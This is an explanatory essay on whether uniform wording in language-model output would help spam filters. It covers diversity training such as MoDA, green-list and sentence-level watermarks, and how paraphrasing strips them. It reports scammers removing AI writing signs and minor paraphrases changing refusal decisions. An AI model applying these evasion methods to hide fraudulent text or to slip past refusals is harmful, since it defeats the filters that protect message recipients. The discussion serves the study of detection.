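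To make wording more uniform, a developer could fine-tune the model on answers in one standard style or reward common phrasing more highly. If filters had to match whole texts, the change would have to be large. In the earlier example with twenty word choices, a fresh sample matched the most likely text about once in 3,500 attempts. For samples to match half the time, the probability of the most likely word at each choice would have to rise from 0.665 to 0.5^(1/20), or 0.966. For a text with 200 choices, it would have to be 0.997, which would leave the model almost no freedom in choosing words.

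Matching a short phrase is a more realistic goal. A phrase that involves three word choices would recur about half the time if the model made its favourite choice with a probability of 0.79 each time. But the model would use its favourite phrases in honest messages as well, so a filter that stored them would match the model's text whether or not it was fraudulent.

People can also remove a model's writing habit from its output once they know about it. After months of online discussion about long dashes as a sign of AI writing, OpenAI found a scam network whose members had either asked the model to leave out the dashes or apparently deleted them by hand.

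Uniform wording does more harm in some tasks than in others. Few readers would mind if every notice of opening hours followed one format, but in a poem the wording is much of what the reader wants. *Forty Shades of Blue* cites research indicating that less varied model output makes the writing people produce with it less creative.

Narrowing a model's range of ideas does more damage than standardising its wording, especially when people search by repeated sampling. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, sixteen independent attempts will include a solution 97 per cent of the time, but sixteen copies of one attempt will do so only 20 per cent of the time. A model could in principle standardise its wording and keep its range of ideas, but this may be hard in code and mathematical proofs, where an unusual method usually produces unusual text.

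On questions that divide people, narrowing can turn the view of a slight majority into the only one a model expresses. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, a model may reasonably suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it changes its suggestions when it learns that the user is vegan. Their experiments showed that one-sided training can weaken this ability to adapt.

Stance-distribution matching is one proposed remedy. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear in answers to a contested question, and a judge model labels the perspective of each answer. Training then raises the reward while keeping the shares close to the target. In experiments, the method increased the reward on one cultural dimension and moved the default answers on another closer to the chosen shares. In theory, the distribution of answers within each perspective is the same as under ordinary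 reinforcement learning. Developers may therefore be able to control one kind of variety without controlling the others, although nobody has used the method to make wording more uniform.

### Variety on request

Several training methods try to restore variety. DivPO teaches a model to prefer rare, good answers to common, poor ones, and DARLING rewards a combination of quality and diversity. Both change the model's behaviour for every prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, which instead makes variety depend on a mode token, a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that assigns the model a numbered role. The user or developer can include or omit this line. Without it, the model gives a single answer as it normally would.

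During training, the model answers each prompt in six roles. Each answer earns

reward = λ_q × Q + λ_d × g × d + penalties

where Q depends on its quality, d measures how much it differs from the other five, and the weights λ_q and λ_d set the importance of each. The penalties are zero or negative, and they discourage tricks such as padding an answer or switching languages to make it look different. The gate g is 1 if the answer meets a minimum standard and 0 if it does not, so a poor answer earns nothing for being unusual.

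The minimum standard varies with the prompt. A reward model first scores five answers from the original model, and the threshold is

τ = s_min + α × (s_max − s_mean)

where s_min, s_max and s_mean are the lowest, highest and average scores. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. A bizarre answer with a score of 3 then gets no reward for diversity.

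The value of d depends on the closest of the other answers:

d_i = min_{j≠i} (1 − cos(e_i, e_j)) / 2

Two of the three suggestions for a free afternoon are for the same walk, and the third is for a film. In the idealised case, the two walks have a cosine of 1, so each gets a d of 0, and the film gets 0.5. An average over the other answers would give each walk 0.25 for differing from the film, even though the walks repeat each other.

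The table shows results for three models, one of which was tested with and without reasoning before it answers. Distance is the average semantic distance between answers to open-ended prompts from the Infinite-Chat collection. Answer quality is measured on NoveltyBench, a set of creative tasks, and general ability is the average percentage score on seven standard tests.

| Model | Distance, before and after | Answer quality, before and after | General ability, before and after |
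|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.13, 0.48 | 4.58, 5.47 | 62.9, 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.14, 0.91 | 4.90, 3.39 | 75.8, 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22, 0.37 | 4.80, 6.17 | 46.7, 51.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.23, 0.53 | 4.14, 2.70 | 44.9, 60.7 |

Without reasoning, Qwen's distance on Infinite-Chat rose by 265 per cent, and its average distance over four collections rose by 155.5 per cent. Asked for a shade of blue 100 times, MoDA gave 40 different shades and the original model gave 18.

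The improvement in general ability should be interpreted more cautiously. The researchers used a role when measuring diversity but not when measuring general ability, so the two results describe different ways of using the model. Two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, accounted for more than four-fifths of Qwen's 10.3-point gain. The original model had scored 22 per cent on TruthfulQA without reasoning but 65 per cent with it, so the training may have brought out knowledge that the model already had. With reasoning, the average gain was one point, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90 to 84 per cent.

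The gate also did not always protect quality. With reasoning, GLM's answers to the same prompt were almost unrelated, at a distance of 0.91, and its quality on NoveltyBench fell by nearly a third. The researchers attribute part of this decline to unnecessary preambles that the reward model did not penalise. Without them, GLM's score rose to 3.30, still below the original 4.14. When asked for ideas for future scientific papers, Qwen without reasoning became only slightly more varied, and its quality fell a little. Still, the quality reward and its threshold evidently matter, because a version trained on diversity alone became much less accurate when it used the roles.

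The researchers built MoDA to make models more useful and did not test it against malware scanners, spam filters or guard models. They warn that it could produce a wider variety of misleading or unsafe answers.

A provider could perhaps offer the varied mode to novelists and withhold it from accounts that send bulk mail, but with MoDA as it stands, this would not help a filter much. MoDA's reward compares meanings, so leaving out the role mainly removes variety of ideas. MoDA does not train the standard mode to use uniform wording, and an ordinary post-trained model can already recommend one novel in six differently worded answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* notes that developers could replace the semantic measure with one of wording, but they would also have to train the standard mode to be more uniform. Even then, the provider would need to know which users had a good reason for variety, and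 a request may reveal little about that, as the invoice reminder shows.

### Watermarks

A statistical watermark identifies text as a model's work by slightly changing which words the model picks. Most watermarks need no training, because a program adds them as the model writes, but training affects how much the program can change the word choices.

In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token. It then adds a small amount to the scores of the green tokens. In the earlier example, "big", "large" and "sizeable" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. If only "large" is green and its score rises by 2, its probability increases from 0.245 to 0.705. A reader doesn't notice the change because all three words fit.

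The lists change from one position to the next, so no word is always green. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens, of which G are green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the detector calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. With γ at 0.25, an unmarked text of 100 tokens has about 25 green ones. A count of 45 gives a z-score of 4.6, which is very unlikely by chance. In a text of 20 tokens, the same share is 9 green tokens, which gives a z-score of only 2.1. About 4 per cent of unmarked texts of that length would have at least 9.

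The method needs places where the model could reasonably use more than one word. Entropy, which measures this freedom, is 1.2 bits for the choice between "big", "large" and "sizeable", and zero if only one word is possible. Suppose a correct answer requires the word "California", which has a score of 10, and a green alternative has a score of 0. Raising the alternative's score by 2 increases its probability from about 0.00005 to 0.0003, so the model still writes "California" nearly every time, and the word carries almost no mark. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows that entropy limits how detectable existing watermarks are. It also finds that applying several watermarks in succession gradually uses up the entropy, so weaker individual marks can be easier to detect in combination.

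Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, contrast a question about where Mount Whitney is with a request for a dreamy haiku about a Californian trail. The haiku leaves the model more choices, so it is easier to watermark. They sorted prompts by the entropy of the model's answers and found that detectors were about ten percentage points less accurate on the fifth with the lowest entropy than on the fifth with the highest. They also note that post-training can leave a model with little entropy.

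Code and factual answers have the same problem, although *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) is more optimistic about some constrained texts. Even when the preceding words nearly determine the next one, there may be several acceptable ways to write the whole passage. A method that chooses between whole passages could use this freedom, whereas one that works token by token fixes the wording too early.

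Training a model to use the same phrases every time would remove the choices that a watermark needs. Some watermarks also reduce variety themselves. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that the Gumbel watermark, a standard design, produces identical outputs when sampled repeatedly, so the researchers had to modify it to get different answers.

Watermarking also disrupted the alignment of all seven instruction-tuned models tested. Repairing this required different answers to choose from. Generating two to four watermarked answers and choosing the best-aligned one restored, and even improved on, the models' original safety, truthfulness and helpfulness, but the models had to write several answers for each one used.

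### Whether watermarks survive rewording

Rewriting a text changes its words, so a watermark in the original wording may disappear. When Bahri and Wieting had another model paraphrase watermarked texts, the watermark detectors did little better than guessing. Detectors based on general signs of machine writing remained about 70 to 80 per cent accurate.

In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much detection fell after rewriting, using texts from two small open models. They set each detector to flag 5 per cent of unmarked texts. The detector found SynthID, a token-level watermark from Google DeepMind, in 96 to 100 per cent of unchanged texts but in only 0.2 to 8.4 per cent of those rewritten by the two stronger rewriting models. Many of the rates after rewriting were no higher than the false-positive rate.

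Their own method puts the mark in the meaning of each sentence. The model writes 64 candidates for the next sentence, and a program converts each candidate's embedding into eight bits. The program then selects the candidate whose bits best match the next part of a secret sequence. If the bits were random, the 64 candidates would include a perfect match only 22 per cent of the time, so the program often uses an imperfect one. The detector looks for the closest alignment between the text and the secret sequence, allowing for sentences that a rewriter has split or joined.

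After the stronger rewriting, this method still detected 44 to 67 per cent of the texts at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. That rate is too high for everyday use, and at 1 per cent, detection fell to 29 to 60 per cent. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates 64 candidates for each sentence. With eight candidates, only 15 to 30 per cent of one model's texts kept a detectable mark after the stronger rewriting.

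AliMark depends on variety of meaning, because 64 paraphrases of one sentence would have similar embeddings and offer few different bit patterns. Post-training reduces variety of meaning more than variety of wording, so it may leave most of the room for token-level marks but less for sentence-level ones. Sentence-level marks still survive rewording better than token-level marks, which may disappear. This comparison is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not measure how post-training affects their method.

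European law now requires marking despite these weaknesses. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, new generative systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, and those already on the market by 2 December. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July.

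Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the EU's AI transparency code requires watermarks in free-form text only when it is longer than 200 tokens. Exempting shorter text makes statistical sense, but the exemption covers many spam and chat messages. The law firm PLMJ says the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable mechanisms and restricts access to specialists. Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026) notes that no common benchmarks exist for judging whether a marking technique works well enough.

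Even a watermark that survived every rewording would show only that a model had written a text. A spam filter could not treat it as proof of bad intent, for the same reason it cannot rely on polished writing.

### Variants as training and test material

Developers can also use a model's varied output to improve the filters. Pinneri and Louizos tried this by training guard models on paraphrases, with mixed results.

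A detector trained on generated text can also catch text that a watermark misses. Bahri and Wieting fine-tuned a small classifier on unmarked answers from the model, another model and people, then combined its score with the watermark's. On the 20 per cent of prompts with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 75 to over 95 per cent. The classifier identified machine-written text, not harmful text. Its training material came from the same two models as the test, so the gain might be smaller with text from an unfamiliar model.

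Spam filters seem to need newer training examples. Toth and colleagues cite an experiment in which conventional classifiers trained on old collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on generated emails. Their own 19,800 variants could serve as training data, but they used them only to test models, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

Testing the variants showed how errors were distributed across emails, which an average does not. Gemini-3.1-Pro classified 73.3 per cent of the individual emails correctly. If its errors had been independent, it would have classified all seven versions of an email correctly only about 11 per cent of the time, but it did so 61 per cent of the time. Most of its errors therefore came from emails that it misjudged repeatedly, while a smaller number depended on the wording.

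The same approach would suit tests of a chatbot's refusals, since *OpenSafeIntent* found that minor paraphrases could change a model's behaviour. If a post-trained model writes the test prompts, it may reword a few ideas many times. A method such as MoDA might widen the range of ideas, but its researchers did not try it for safety testing.

### Predictability and diversity

Post-training is partly meant to narrow the range of a model's output. Dierking and colleagues note that developers want desirable behaviour to be reliable and undesirable behaviour to be rare. Testing is also easier when a model treats similar requests similarly, and someone who asks for a date of birth needs only one answer.

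Variety also makes a set of answers more likely to include a bad one. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, six independent answers have a 5.9 per cent chance of including at least one that is unsafe, while for six near-copies of one answer the chance stays close to 1 per cent. The case for predictability is therefore strongest where one bad answer can do serious harm, as in medicine. Diversity is more valuable where people can discard the failures, as with story openings, scientific hypotheses and test inputs.

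A developer can train a model to be consistent in some respects and varied in others. Whether the model helps with a request should depend on the request's meaning and context, so a paraphrase should not change the decision, though the wording of the help can still vary. *OpenSafeIntent* recommends training models to choose reliably between full help, limited help and refusal. This would address inconsistent refusals without giving novelists the same opening every time.

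### Downloadable models

A developer can enforce these choices only on people who use the model through the developer's service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can train it further, change how it samples, and decide whether to run the watermarking program.

Further training can change a model's defaults quickly, as it did in the experiments by Dierking and colleagues. They trained values rather than wording, but a default style might be just as easy to change.

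A developer could try to build a watermark into a model's parameters. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the European code suggested this for open-weight models. Freshfields describes the final requirements for model-level marking as softer.

Criminals already use more than one model. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware. The group had also asked ChatGPT about automating more of this work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead.

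One developer's restrictions can affect only the harmful text that its own models write. Suppose that its models write 40 per cent of all spam and that a filter can detect their watermark in half of those messages. The filter would recognise 20 per cent of all spam by the watermark, and less if spammers moved to another model. Uniform wording would have the same limit and would make the service worse for every honest user. Training filters on varied examples is therefore a better choice, since it can still help when the text comes from another developer's model.
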